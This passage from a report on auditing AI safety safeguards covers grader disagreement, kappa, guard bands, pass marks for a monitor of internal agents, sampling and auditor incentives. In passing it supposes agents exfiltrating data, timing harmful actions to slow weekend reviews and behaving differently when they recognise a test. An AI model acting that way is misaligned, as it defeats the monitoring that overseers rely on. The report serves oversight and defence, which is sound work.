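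Auditors of the invented monitor would face a comparable choice about whether to count an alert as a catch if it arrives after the agent has finished copying the database. If 20 of the 184 alerts were that late, the catch rate would be 92% if late alerts count and 82% if they don't.

### When people and automated graders disagree

Many tests have no answer key, so someone has to judge whether a response was safe. In the February 2025 exercise, the institutes compared their own judgements with those of an automated grader, an AI model that assesses other models' answers. The judgements differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%.

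The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The grader often accepted the warning as sufficient. It also made plain mistakes. In one French test, a model told to protect the password "Delta012" replied that it couldn't reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012", and the grader concluded that the secret was safe.

Disagreement was greater when the institutes graded agents, which requires the grader to follow a whole series of actions. UK AISI reports that one grader disagreed with people about 23% of the time on average, and another about 28%. The models and tasks differed from those in the earlier exercise, so the increase is only suggestive.

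Averages also hide errors that run in opposite directions. Japan's section of the agent report compares people with one automated grader on tasks in English. In one group, people judged a model's behavior safe in 28% of cases and the grader did in 72%. In another group, the figures were 84% for people and 28% for the grader. An auditor could not correct such a grader by subtracting a fixed amount from its scores.

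Human annotators are a better reference than these graders, but they disagree too. Vij and colleagues report that annotators sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again, which is a failure of repeatability. In another case, a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Another prompt asked for T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which the test treated as copyrighted. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

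*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a short report by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, found room for interpretation within a single language, even though the institutes had detailed guides and had discussed the criteria at length.

The agent exercise offers a rough comparison between two teams of people. Japan, Australia and Korea checked Singapore's grades for the English tasks, and the Japanese and Australian sections of the report give pass rates for what appear to be the same runs:

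| English tasks | Number | Model A: Japan / Australia | Model B: Japan / Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for fraud | 64 | 58% / 56% | 44% / 44% |
| User asks for a data leak | 29 | 31% / 34% | 10% / 10% |
| Harmless request, hidden instruction to commit fraud | 13 | 31% / 31% | 15% / 23% |
| Harmless request, hidden instruction to leak data | 25 | 84% / 84% | 4% / 4% |
| Harmless but vague or risky request | 25 | 68% / 72% | 28% / 12% |

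In most rows, the teams differ by at most one task. The exception is Model B on the vague requests, where the teams recorded seven passes (28%) and three (12%). The report doesn't explain the gap. Australia attributes the low rate mainly to tools that failed to run, and Seah and colleagues note that some annotators marked unclear cases as a pass or fail while others marked them as not applicable, so the teams may have treated technical failures differently.

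Similar pass rates don't prove that the teams agreed on individual tasks, because two teams could each pass 44% of the runs but pass different ones. Measuring agreement requires comparing the verdicts task by task.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two auditors each decide whether the invented developer meets 50 requirements for its safeguards, which auditors call controls. Their verdicts are as follows:

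| | Auditor B: met | Auditor B: unmet |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A: met** | 40 | 4 |
| **Auditor A: unmet** | 4 | 2 |

The two auditors agree on 42 of the 50 controls, or 84%. Chance alone would produce about 79% agreement, because each auditor rated 44 controls (88%) as met. If they had assigned those ratings at random, both would have said "met" 77.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.88) and "unmet" 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12).

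Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The value is so low because each auditor found six unmet controls but only two were the same, as the table shows.

Kappa depends heavily on how common failures are. If the auditors had agreed on 21 met and 21 unmet controls and disputed the same eight, agreement would again be 84%, but kappa would be 0.68. Kappa therefore tends to be low when nearly everything passes, even if the auditors seldom disagree. This is partly an advantage for a safety audit, because readers care most about the few failures, and raw agreement can look excellent when the auditors find completely different ones. Some people nevertheless consider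 it a defect of the measure.

The Japanese results from February 2025 illustrate this with real data. A person and the automated grader each judged 400 answers from each of two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the person found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers the grader also found unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Kappa, calculated from the counts | 0.62 | 0.52 |

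Agreement was higher for Model 2, but the grader missed nearly two-thirds of that model's unacceptable answers. These figures may make the grader look more accurate than it was, because the annotators could see its verdicts while they worked. In the agent exercise, the organisers kept the grader's verdicts off the main grading sheet.

Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of disagreements. In all 59 disagreements in the Japanese data, the grader accepted an answer that the person rejected, which suggests bias. Each of the invented auditors was stricter in four of their eight disagreements. If auditor B had been stricter in all eight, kappa would have risen only from 0.24 to about 0.29. A report on two auditors should therefore include the full table of verdicts as well as kappa.

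### From test answers to whole companies

None of the joint exercises had two auditors judge the same company. The annotators were all given the same material to grade, either a finished answer or a record of an agent's actions. An auditor who has to decide whether staff "investigate alerts promptly" must also choose which records to read, whom to interview, and how much weight to give each.

At the invented developer, staff review 95% of alerts within four hours. One auditor might consider that fast enough. Another might notice that most late reviews happen at weekends, when an agent could work undisturbed, and rate the control as unmet. Auditors will probably agree less on such questions than on short answers, though the exercises can't show how much less.

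Hospital accreditation, factory inspection and the certification of management systems also depend on this kind of judgement. In any of these fields, the direct way to measure agreement is to send two teams to the same site, keep them apart until both have recorded their verdicts, and compare the verdicts for each control. If the teams talk first, they may agree only because one persuaded the other.

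OpenAI's four current assessors can't provide such a measurement, since each has its own questions and terms.

### Which differences are legitimate

Auditors who look in different places should find different faults. If one examines the monitor's filters and another examines the staff who handle its alerts, their lists of faults may both be correct even if they have nothing in common. The developer should repair every fault on either list, not only those that both auditors found.

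A small overlap between two broad searches can help estimate how many faults both auditors missed. If two auditors independently search the whole monitoring system and each finds eight faults, three of them the same, they have found 13 between them. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The same calculation gives 8 × 8 / 3, or about 21 faults in total, of which about eight remain undiscovered. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. The true number is probably higher, because both auditors tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones.

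Differences that come from an openly stated choice are legitimate too. METR's time horizons for Sol and the two scores for Astra are all acceptable as long as readers know which rule or harness produced each one. They become misleading when someone omits that information or compares results that measure different things.

An unnoticed fault in a test, like the one in Singapore's first mathematics result, is an error that the auditors should find and correct. They can do this only if they keep their code, settings and logs and are allowed to share them. An auditor of a frontier AI developer may need the developer's permission to share them, so the contract should settle this before the work starts.

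The hardest disagreements are those in which two auditors apply the same criterion to the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts. One of them may have been careless, or the criterion may be too vague to decide the case. In the agent exercise, annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. More training in grading wouldn't settle that, because somebody first has to decide what the agent should do.

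## How a tolerance can be set

A tolerance should follow from the decision the audit is meant to inform. Suppose the invented developer's board will let its internal agents work without a person approving each step if the monitor is good enough. If the auditor wrongly passes the monitor, the agents run under a safeguard that misses too much, while a wrong fail means staff keep approving steps the monitor could have handled.

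The relative cost of these errors determines how sure the auditor should be before passing the monitor:

probability needed = cost of a wrong pass / (cost of a wrong pass + cost of a wrong fail)

If the board considers a wrong pass 19 times as bad as a wrong fail, the auditor should pass the monitor only if it is at least 95% (19/20) likely to meet the requirement. If the two errors were equally bad, 50% would be enough.

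Nobody can accurately estimate how much harm an escaped agent would do, but a rough ratio is still useful. A ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 91% and a ratio of 30 gives 97%, so a board that can't choose between them still knows it needs much more than a 50% chance. The formula also treats every wrong pass as equally harmful, although a monitor that catches 89% is barely worse than one that catches 90%, and one that catches 60% is far worse.

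*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes for a joint committee of measurement bodies, treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision. The guide mostly concerns products and instruments, but it separates two limits that a safety audit also needs. The requirement applies to the true value (the monitor must actually catch at least 90%), while the pass mark applies to the measured value. Metrologists call the gap between these limits a guard band. Materiality helps people choose the requirement, and measurement error determines the size of the guard band.

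### Materiality and the tolerable deviation rate

In financial auditing, an error is material if it would matter to someone who relies on the accounts. American auditors use a Supreme Court test, quoted in Weaver's *What Makes an Audit Issue "Material"?*, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. For the invented monitor, a shortfall is material if it would have changed the board's decision to let the agents work unsupervised.

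Auditors also set a "tolerable misstatement" for individual accounts under *AS 2105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of American public companies. This limit has to be low enough that errors in several accounts are unlikely to add up to a material misstatement.

Safeguards need the same treatment, because losses accumulate across four stages: coverage, detection, review and the staff's response. If the invented developer had to reach only 90% at each stage, it could pass every test and still respond properly to just 66% of attempts (0.9⁴). It would need about 93% at each stage to reach 75% overall.

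For internal controls, auditors use a tolerable deviation rate. PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines it as the highest rate of departures from a control that the auditor would accept without reducing their planned reliance on it. An auditor who relies heavily on a control and has no other test of it might choose 5% or less. If the auditor relies on it less or has other evidence, 10% or more may be reasonable.

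The PCAOB allows some departures partly because a missing approval doesn't always mean a wrong payment. Similarly, reviewing an alert after five hours instead of four usually causes no harm. This reasoning is weaker for AI agents, though, because a capable agent could time its harmful actions to coincide with slow reviews.

The allowance for immaterial shortfalls should also be made only once. If the board chose 90% because it can accept one miss in ten, it has already decided where a shortfall starts to matter, and an auditor shouldn't call 88% "substantial compliance" just because two points sound small.

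### A pass mark for the monitor

The auditor now plants 400 incidents in the traffic that the monitor receives, and checks coverage separately. The monitor flags 372 of them, or 93%, against a requirement of 90%. The auditor can work out the pass mark in five steps:

1. **Sampling error.** If the true catch rate is exactly 90%, results from 400 randomly drawn incidents have a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points.
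2. **Differences between auditors.** Set-up and scoring vary from one auditor to another. Assume that this adds a standard deviation of 2.0 points.
3. **Total.** The two combine to √(1.5² + 2.0²), or 2.5 points.
4. **Guard band.** For one-sided 95% confidence, the normal distribution gives a multiplier of 1.64, and 1.64 × 2.5 is 4.1 points.
5. **Pass mark.** The monitor passes at 94.1% or more, which means at least 377 of the 400 incidents.

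The result of 93% is therefore inconclusive. By OIML's method, if the auditor knew little about the monitor beforehand, it is about 88% likely to meet the requirement, which is less than the 95% the board wanted.

An auditor who allowed only for sampling error would have set the pass mark at about 92.5% and passed the monitor. This mistake is easy to make. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators report standard errors or confidence intervals, but these usually leave out differences between auditors.

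A result of 93% would still fail if more incidents were planted, because even an unlimited number would lower the pass mark only to 93.3%. Adding a second auditor would lower it further, to 92.9%, because the average of two independent auditors' results, with 400 incidents each, has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. An average of 93% would then just pass.

The board's view of the costs also moves the pass mark:

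| Cost of a wrong pass, relative to a wrong fail | Probability needed | Pass mark | Verdict on 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90.0% | Pass |
| 4 | 80% | 92.1% | Pass |
| 9 | 90% | 93.2% | Inconclusive |
| 19 | 95% | 94.1% | Inconclusive |
| 99 | 99% | 95.8% | Inconclusive |

In the top row, the auditor compares the measured figure directly with the requirement. Metrologists call this simple acceptance, and some certifiers use it routinely. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rule* (2022) makes it the testing company's default, and reports that follow this default don't state the measurement uncertainty. OIML points out that such a verdict can have a 50% chance of being wrong when the figure is near the limit. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, states in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) that simple acceptance criteria can't define a valid decision rule on their own.

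Simple acceptance can work if there is also a limit on measurement error. In one OIML example, an inspector may use simple acceptance on a measuring instrument only if the uncertainty of the check is at most a third of the instrument's permitted error. A shop scale is easy to check that precisely, but the uncertainty in checking the monitor is large compared with the few points that separate a good result from a bad one.

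A guard band protects the public at the developer's expense. The following table shows how often monitors of different quality would pass a test with 400 incidents, on the same assumptions:

| True catch rate | Passes if the mark is 90% | Passes if the mark is 94.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 22% | 1% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% |
| 93% | 90% | 32% |
| 97% | Over 99% | 91% |

A developer would need a monitor with a true catch rate of about 97% to pass nine times out of ten. Its engineers may find that unfair when the requirement is 90%. They could reasonably ask for more precise auditing, which would lower the pass mark without increasing the risk to anyone else.

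Sometimes the margin should favour the developer instead. In OIML's example of a speeding ticket, police using a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h. Similarly, a regulator that wants to fine a developer would need a measured catch rate of 85.9% or less to show, at 95% confidence, that the monitor fell short of 90%.

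A result between 85.9% and 94.1% is not enough for the regulator to show a breach or for the developer to show compliance. The rule should therefore set in advance what happens until there is enough evidence to decide. For the board's decision, the cautious choice is to keep a person approving each step until then.

### How far apart two auditors may be

A different limit applies when two auditors test the same version of the monitor. The ISO 5725 series of international standards on measurement accuracy calls it the reproducibility limit. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2003), whose text is identical to ISO 5725-6, derives it as follows.

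If each result has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. For a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, and 1.96 × √2 is 2.77. The standard rounds this to 2.8 to give non-statisticians a simple rule.

For the monitor, the limit is 2.8 × 2.5 = 7 points, so two auditors who each plant 400 incidents should differ by no more than about that much in 95% of cases. A difference between 92% and 88% is unremarkable, even though the results fall on either side of 90%. A difference of 10 points would be a reason to investigate, though about one pair in twenty will exceed the limit by chance.

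When one auditor repeats the test with new incidents and changes nothing else, the results differ only because of sampling error, so the repeatability limit is 2.8 × 1.5, or about 4 points. If two auditors each ran the test four times and averaged their results, the limit for the difference between their averages would fall only from 7 points to 6.

Two auditors' results can be within the limit and still lead to different verdicts. For example, 95% passes and 89% is inconclusive, though they are only 6 points apart. This can happen because the limit is used to check whether the auditors' measurements are compatible, while the pass mark is used to judge how strong the evidence from a single measurement is.

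Neither calculation detects a bias that both auditors share, such as planting incidents that are easier to spot than real ones. OIML assumes that whoever takes a measurement has already corrected for every significant systematic error they recognise.

### How many records to check

Many commitments are about what staff do. The hypothetical developer promises that staff investigate every alert, and the auditor can test this by reading the records of a random sample of closed alerts. The auditor counts a record that shows no investigation as an exception.

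If a proportion p of all records are exceptions, the chance that a random sample of n records contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The sample must be large enough that this chance is at most 5% when p equals the tolerable rate. For a tolerable rate of 5%, 59 records are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If those 59 records contain no exceptions, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. To conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 records without an exception.

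The PCAOB gives nearly the same figure. In its example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor tests 60 items. An auditor who finds no deviations may accept the control, and one who finds two or more may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is too high. The example doesn't cover a single deviation, but one is too many for 95% confidence, because a sample of 60 would contain at most one deviation about 19% of the time if the true rate were 5%.

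A limit of zero exceptions is hard on good developers. If exceptions really make up 1% of the records, a sample of 59 will contain at least one about 45% of the time. The auditor can make this error rarer by reading more records and allowing an exception or two:

| Exceptions allowed | Records needed to support a rate under 5% | Chance that a developer with a true rate of 1% fails that check | Records needed to support a rate under 1% |
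|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 24% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 13% | 628 |

The auditor has to choose the row before starting. If an auditor who finds one exception in 59 records can then read 34 more to try to pass the developer under the second row, the chance of wrongly passing a developer with a 5% exception rate rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

These figures assume random sampling from a complete set of records. If the developer picks the 59 alerts, or the auditor takes them all from one quiet week, the calculation doesn't support conclusions about the whole year. The PCAOB also tells auditors that they can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor who samples closed alerts won't find an alert that the system failed to log. To find one, the auditor would have to start from the agents' activity and trace it forward. If the auditor can't check a selected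 item because its record is missing, the PCAOB would ordinarily have the auditor count it as a deviation.

The sample size hardly depends on the number of records, unless there are very few. A sample of 59 records supports the same statement about the rate of neglect among 5,000 alerts as among five million, but a 5% rate means 250 neglected alerts in the first case and 250,000 in the second. For the agents that could do the most damage, the auditor may prefer to read every record. The PCAOB recommends this for items where the auditor can't justify accepting any sampling risk.

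### Findings that are not numbers

Auditors often give grades, such as rating a developer's incident response as strong, adequate, weak or absent. The rule of 2.8 standard deviations doesn't apply to such grades, because ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) covers only results on a continuous scale. Averaging grades is also misleading, since the step from adequate to weak may matter far more than the step from strong to adequate.

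A trial can still show how far apart two auditors' grades normally are. Suppose several auditors independently grade the same case files, and in 100 comparisons between pairs of auditors, the grades match in 70, differ by one in 26, and differ by more than one in 4. A tolerance of one grade would then be sensible, because it covers 96% of the comparisons.

If the pass line lies between "adequate" and "weak", two auditors who give those grades are only one step apart but disagree about whether the developer passes. The rule should therefore allow auditors to differ by at most one grade and require further review of any difference across the pass line. Where a wrong pass would be very harmful, the equivalent of a guard band is to require "strong" from a single auditor, or at least "adequate" from each of two.

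Precise descriptions of the grades should reduce disagreement. "Adequate" could require, among other things, that staff investigated at least 95% of sampled alerts within four hours, including at weekends. This works less well for questions such as whether employees feel free to report a problem. For these, the auditor can describe typical cases for each grade, but two careful people may still interpret the same interviews differently.

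For some criteria, no deviation is acceptable, because a single breach could cause serious harm or show that someone meant to deceive the auditor. At the invented developer, two such criteria might be that nobody alters the monitor's logs and that no agent holds the credentials to switch the monitor off.

Under PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment*, a small misstatement in financial statements can be material if someone made it intentionally. An illegal payment of a trivial amount can also be material if it could plausibly lead to a large liability or loss of revenue. By the same logic, one falsified log entry at an AI developer matters more than fifty late reviews, and the auditor should ask what else the person who falsified it had access to.

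A clean sample cannot prove that an absolute criterion has been met, so the auditor has to check every record, probably with software, or test whether the system makes a breach impossible. An apparent breach may be a logging fault, so the auditor should confirm it before reporting it.

It is sensible to set few such criteria. If a developer would fail its audit over one late review in a million, its staff would have a strong reason to hide late reviews, and the auditor would soon be under pressure to excuse them.

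### What if nobody knows how much auditors vary?

For most AI safeguards, nobody does. The 2.0 points in the monitor example are invented, and the results depend heavily on them:

| Assumed standard deviation between auditors | Pass mark | Largest expected difference between two auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 92.5% | 4 points |
| 1 point | 93.0% | 5 points |
| 2 points | 94.1% | 7 points |
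| 4 points | 97.0% | 12 points |

The ISO 5725 check is meant only for standardised methods whose standard deviations people already know. Few methods for testing AI safeguards would qualify.

Auditors can begin by estimating how much their results vary. According to ISO, the series' basic method can also give a preliminary estimate for measurements that aren't yet standardised. For the monitor, several auditors would test the same version separately, and the spread of their results would replace the invented figure.

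The guard band should be wider if only a few auditors take part. OIML describes a laboratory that tests animals for the steroid nandrolone. The laboratory adds a known amount of the steroid to ten clean samples, much as an auditor plants incidents, and measures how much its results vary. Because ten is a small number, it uses a multiplier of 1.83 instead of 1.64. If the 2.5 points for the monitor came from ten trial audits, the pass mark would be 94.6%. With only three trial audits, the multiplier would be 2.92 and the pass mark 97.3%.

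Some electrical laboratories skip the calculation. They control their equipment, conditions, procedures and staff so tightly that they treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible. Safety auditors can't do this yet, given that government institutes running the same public test got different results because of settings they hadn't noticed.

A preliminary estimate gives auditors a pass mark that they can defend and later improve. But it is a weak basis for accusing an auditor of poor work because their result differs from a colleague's by 8 points. It also may not apply to other safeguards, such as a model's refusal to help with weapons.

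### Do the numbers promise too much precision?

A pass mark of 94.1% rests on an assumed variation between auditors, an assumed normal distribution and a board's rough view of costs, so it is less exact than it looks. Readers may still trust it more than an experienced auditor's judgment that the monitor was "probably good enough".

An auditor who relies on experience and accepts 93% but rejects 85% also has a pass mark, somewhere between the two. If the auditor pre-registers it, the developer and the public can argue about it. The PCAOB permits both statistical and nonstatistical sampling and expects professional judgement in both, so auditors can use both judgement and numbers. They could also report the pass mark as "about 94%" and list the assumptions beside it.

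This is a good argument for explicit limits on things that auditors already count, but not for turning everything into a count. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. Numerical tolerances could similarly draw auditors away from questions about management and culture. Brundage and colleagues have a related worry that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise.

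### Can a wide tolerance excuse poor auditing?

If auditors work carelessly, their results vary more, and a tolerance based on that variation gets wider. With a standard deviation of 4 points between auditors, one could report 95% and another 84%, and the difference would still be within the 12-point limit. Both could then say their work met the standard.

The guard band partly corrects for this, because careless auditing also raises the pass mark, to 97%, so a developer that needs to pass has a reason to want careful auditors. But when a regulator has to prove a failure, careless auditing lowers the mark for a clear failure from 85.9% to 83%, so a developer that expects a fine would benefit from it.

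A cap on the variation would deal with both cases. It would work like OIML's condition for simple acceptance, under which an inspector can't use a check that is too imprecise. For the monitor, the rules could accept an audit as evidence only if its total standard deviation is 2.5 points or less. Whoever sets the cap should base it on trials with competent auditors working carefully, not on the variation that is usual in the market.

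A cap stops careless auditors from widening their own tolerance, but it doesn't catch a mistake that all auditors make. If they all use the same easy incidents, their results will vary little and stay well within the cap. Only a test with a known right answer could reveal the mistake.

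## How auditors can be checked

Auditors who all plant the same easy incidents can agree closely and all be wrong. Two of them might report 92% and 91% for a monitor that really catches 80%. Each result has three parts:

result = true value + shared error + the auditor's own error

Subtracting one auditor's result from another's cancels the true value and any error they share, leaving only the difference between their own errors. Comparing auditors who use the same method therefore can't reveal an error in that method, however many take part. Finding such an error requires a different method or a case with a known answer. The AI system can also cause a shared error, because a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test skews every auditor's result in the same direction.

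Five kinds of check are available, and each would miss something that another could find:

| Check | What it detects | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second team repeats part of the work | Invented or careless results | Errors in a method that both teams use | A fraction of a second audit |
| Two audits in parallel | Differences in scope, evidence and judgement | Errors that both auditors make | About twice the fees and twice the demands on the developer's staff |
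| Proficiency test | Inaccurate measurements, including those that all auditors get wrong | Careless work on ordinary audits | Building a common test object and establishing the right answer |
| Seeded defects | Faults that the auditor overlooks | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant | Secrecy, and some risk to live systems |
| Inspection of audit files | Conclusions without enough evidence behind them | Facts that never reached the file | A permanent body with expert staff |

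### Repeating an audit in part or in full

A second team could replay a random fifth of the auditor's planted incidents and reread a random fifth of the alert records, without the auditor knowing which. This would strongly deter auditors from making results up, because one who invented ten results would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one checked.

The second team should test the same version of the monitor soon after the first team, or a different result will prove little. It needs the auditor's instructions but shouldn't see the auditor's results, because people who know the expected answer tend to find it.

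A repeat also keeps the first auditor's choices, so if the first auditor never looked at weekend alerts, the second team won't either. In a parallel audit, both auditors start from the criteria and decide for themselves what to test and whom to interview, so comparing their conclusions shows how much the result depends on who did the work. A regulator could limit the cost by ordering parallel audits at a few randomly chosen developers each year, or only for the criteria that require the most judgement.

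A cheaper option, which Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggested to Jefferson Public Radio, is for evaluators to share the results of their work so that other evaluators can judge its quality. This would expose weak reasoning, though a reader can't easily notice a test that the auditor left out.

### Proficiency tests

Laboratories that analyse blood or drinking water regularly take part in proficiency tests. An organiser sends them identical samples, and they return their measurements. The organiser then compares each result with a reference value:

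score = (result − reference value) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

U₁ is the expanded uncertainty of the laboratory's result and U₂ is that of the reference value. An expanded uncertainty is usually two standard deviations, so the true value should lie within that distance of the result about 95% of the time. A score from −1 to 1 is acceptable.

For AI auditors, the sample could be a frozen copy of the invented monitor. The organiser runs about 740 incidents through it and finds a catch rate of 92%, with an expanded uncertainty of 2 points from sampling. An auditor tests the same copy and reports 84%, with an expanded uncertainty of 5 points, which is twice the standard deviation assumed earlier for an auditor who plants 400 incidents. The score is −8 / √(5² + 2²), or about −1.5, so the auditor fails. The next step is to find out why. The auditor may have overlooked a second queue to which the monitor sends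 some alerts.

One failure is a reason to investigate, but withdrawing an auditor's licence over it would be harsh, because a competent auditor will exceed the limit by chance about one time in twenty. An auditor can also pass by reporting more uncertainty. With an expanded uncertainty of 10 points, the same result of 84% scores only −0.8. The organiser should therefore set a maximum uncertainty as well as a maximum score.

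The hardest part is establishing the reference value. If the organiser has to use the average of the participants' results, the test again measures agreement, and an error they share goes unnoticed. Even the organiser's figure of 92% is limited by the 740 incidents it is based on. One solution is to use a system whose correct value is known by design, such as a simple artificial monitor programmed to ignore exactly 8% of incidents. The reference value is then certain, but the system is much simpler than anything a developer would use.

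Auditors who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, so a high score shows what they can do, which may be better than the work clients ordinarily get.

### Seeded defects

An oversight body can test auditors during ordinary audits by planting defects for them to find. These defects are different from the incidents that auditors plant to test a monitor. For example, before the auditor arrives, a few trusted employees at the invented developer might mark an unopened alert as reviewed, remove an agent from the coverage list and alter a log entry.

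Suppose an auditor finds 12 of 20 planted defects. The detection rate is 60%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The auditor may be missing anywhere from about a fifth to almost two-thirds of such defects.

| Defects planted | Defects found | 95% interval for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 36% to 81% |
| 20 | 20 | 83% to 100% |
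| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% |

An oversight body would not want to plant 100 defects in one audit, but it could plant 20 in each of five audits by the same firm and combine the results, provided the defects were about equally hard to find.

The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults the auditor missed. If an auditor who detects 60% of faults finds nine real ones, there are about 15 in total, six of them still undiscovered. Using both ends of the interval for 12 out of 20 gives an estimated total of 11 to 25. The true number could easily be higher, because people plant the kinds of fault they can imagine, which auditors can also think to look for.

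False alarms matter for the auditor as they do for the monitor, so the oversight body should also count how many correct records the auditor reports as faulty.

Planting defects in a live monitor is dangerous, since a real agent could exploit the gap. Altering records or a copy of the system is safer. The oversight body should keep a sealed, dated list of the defects and confirm afterwards that staff have removed every one. The list also stops a developer from claiming that a real fault was planted. The auditor should see the list before publishing, so that the report doesn't blame the developer for a planted defect.

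### When two results are too far apart

Two auditors each plant 400 incidents in the same version of the monitor. One reports 95% and the other 84%. The difference of 11 points exceeds the 7-point tolerance worked out earlier, so something is probably wrong. The auditors and the developer should have agreed on a procedure before anyone knew the results. It could have four steps:

1. **Check the evidence.** The auditors exchange logs, settings and scoring rules, and confirm that they tested the same version. If they find a mistake, they correct it and keep the original figure on record.
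2. **Repeat part of the work.** Each auditor runs 200 of the other's incidents through their own set-up. If the catch rate goes with the incidents, one set was harder than the other. If it goes with the auditor, the set-up or the scoring differs.
3. **Appoint a third auditor.** Someone other than the developer makes the choice, and the third auditor works from the criteria without seeing either result.
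4. **Publish both results.** The report gives both original figures, the third result and whatever explanation the auditors found. If they found none, it states that too.

In the meantime, as after any inconclusive result, staff keep approving each step.

The third result shouldn't be used to decide between the first two, because the third auditor may use the same easy incidents as one of the others, in which case a two-to-one majority means very little. The auditors also shouldn't average the two figures, because the average, 89.5%, describes neither test and would hide the disagreement from the reader.

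The number of times a test is repeated should be fixed in advance, because auditors who keep repeating it until their results agree will eventually get agreement by chance. Two auditors also have a reason to compare results early, since a disagreement means extra work for both. To prevent this, they could submit sealed results to the oversight body on the same day.

Some pairs of auditors who agree should go through the first step as well. If people examine the evidence only after a disagreement, they will miss any mistake that both auditors made.

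### What happened when plants stopped paying their auditors

Many auditors depend on the companies they audit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described an auditor's worry about publishing an unfavourable report as "Is my business going to dry up?" (CNBC, 2026). Nobody has run an experiment on whether this dependence affects AI audits, but there is a good experiment from another field.

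*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had hired and paid auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, could take on at most 15 plants a year and had to leave a plant after three years. The regulator could ban an auditor for false reports. Despite these rules, plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees.

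The researchers took all 473 plants in two regions that appeared to be subject to the audit rule and randomly put about half of them under a new arrangement, which had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit.
- **Repeat measurements.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
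- **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants too. For airborne particles, the results were as follows:

| Plants that chose their own auditors | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
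|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

The auditors' readings were remarkably consistent and mostly false. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit.

The new arrangement reduced such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firms reported higher pollution where the central fund paid them, so better firms joining the new arrangement can't explain the result. Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement, where auditors placed 39% of the particle readings just within the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

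The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose if auditors reported honestly.

Duflo and colleagues can't say which part of the arrangement made the difference, since every plant in the new group received all of them. Reported pollution in that group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also think the parts depend on each other. For example, a fixed fee is little use if a plant can still pick a lenient auditor or pay a bribe that nobody will detect.

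For safety audits of AI developers, the experiment is good evidence that changing how auditors get their work and pay can change what they report. It also suggests that rotation and certification, which Gujarat already had, aren't enough without these changes. The size of the effect may not carry over, because it is harder for a second team to remeasure whether managers listen to warnings than to remeasure a chimney's emissions with the same instrument.

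Proficiency tests and seeded defects would be a better basis for an accuracy bonus than agreement with a second auditor who uses the same method, because whoever sets them knows the right answers. A bonus based on agreement would also pay auditors when they both made the same mistake.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

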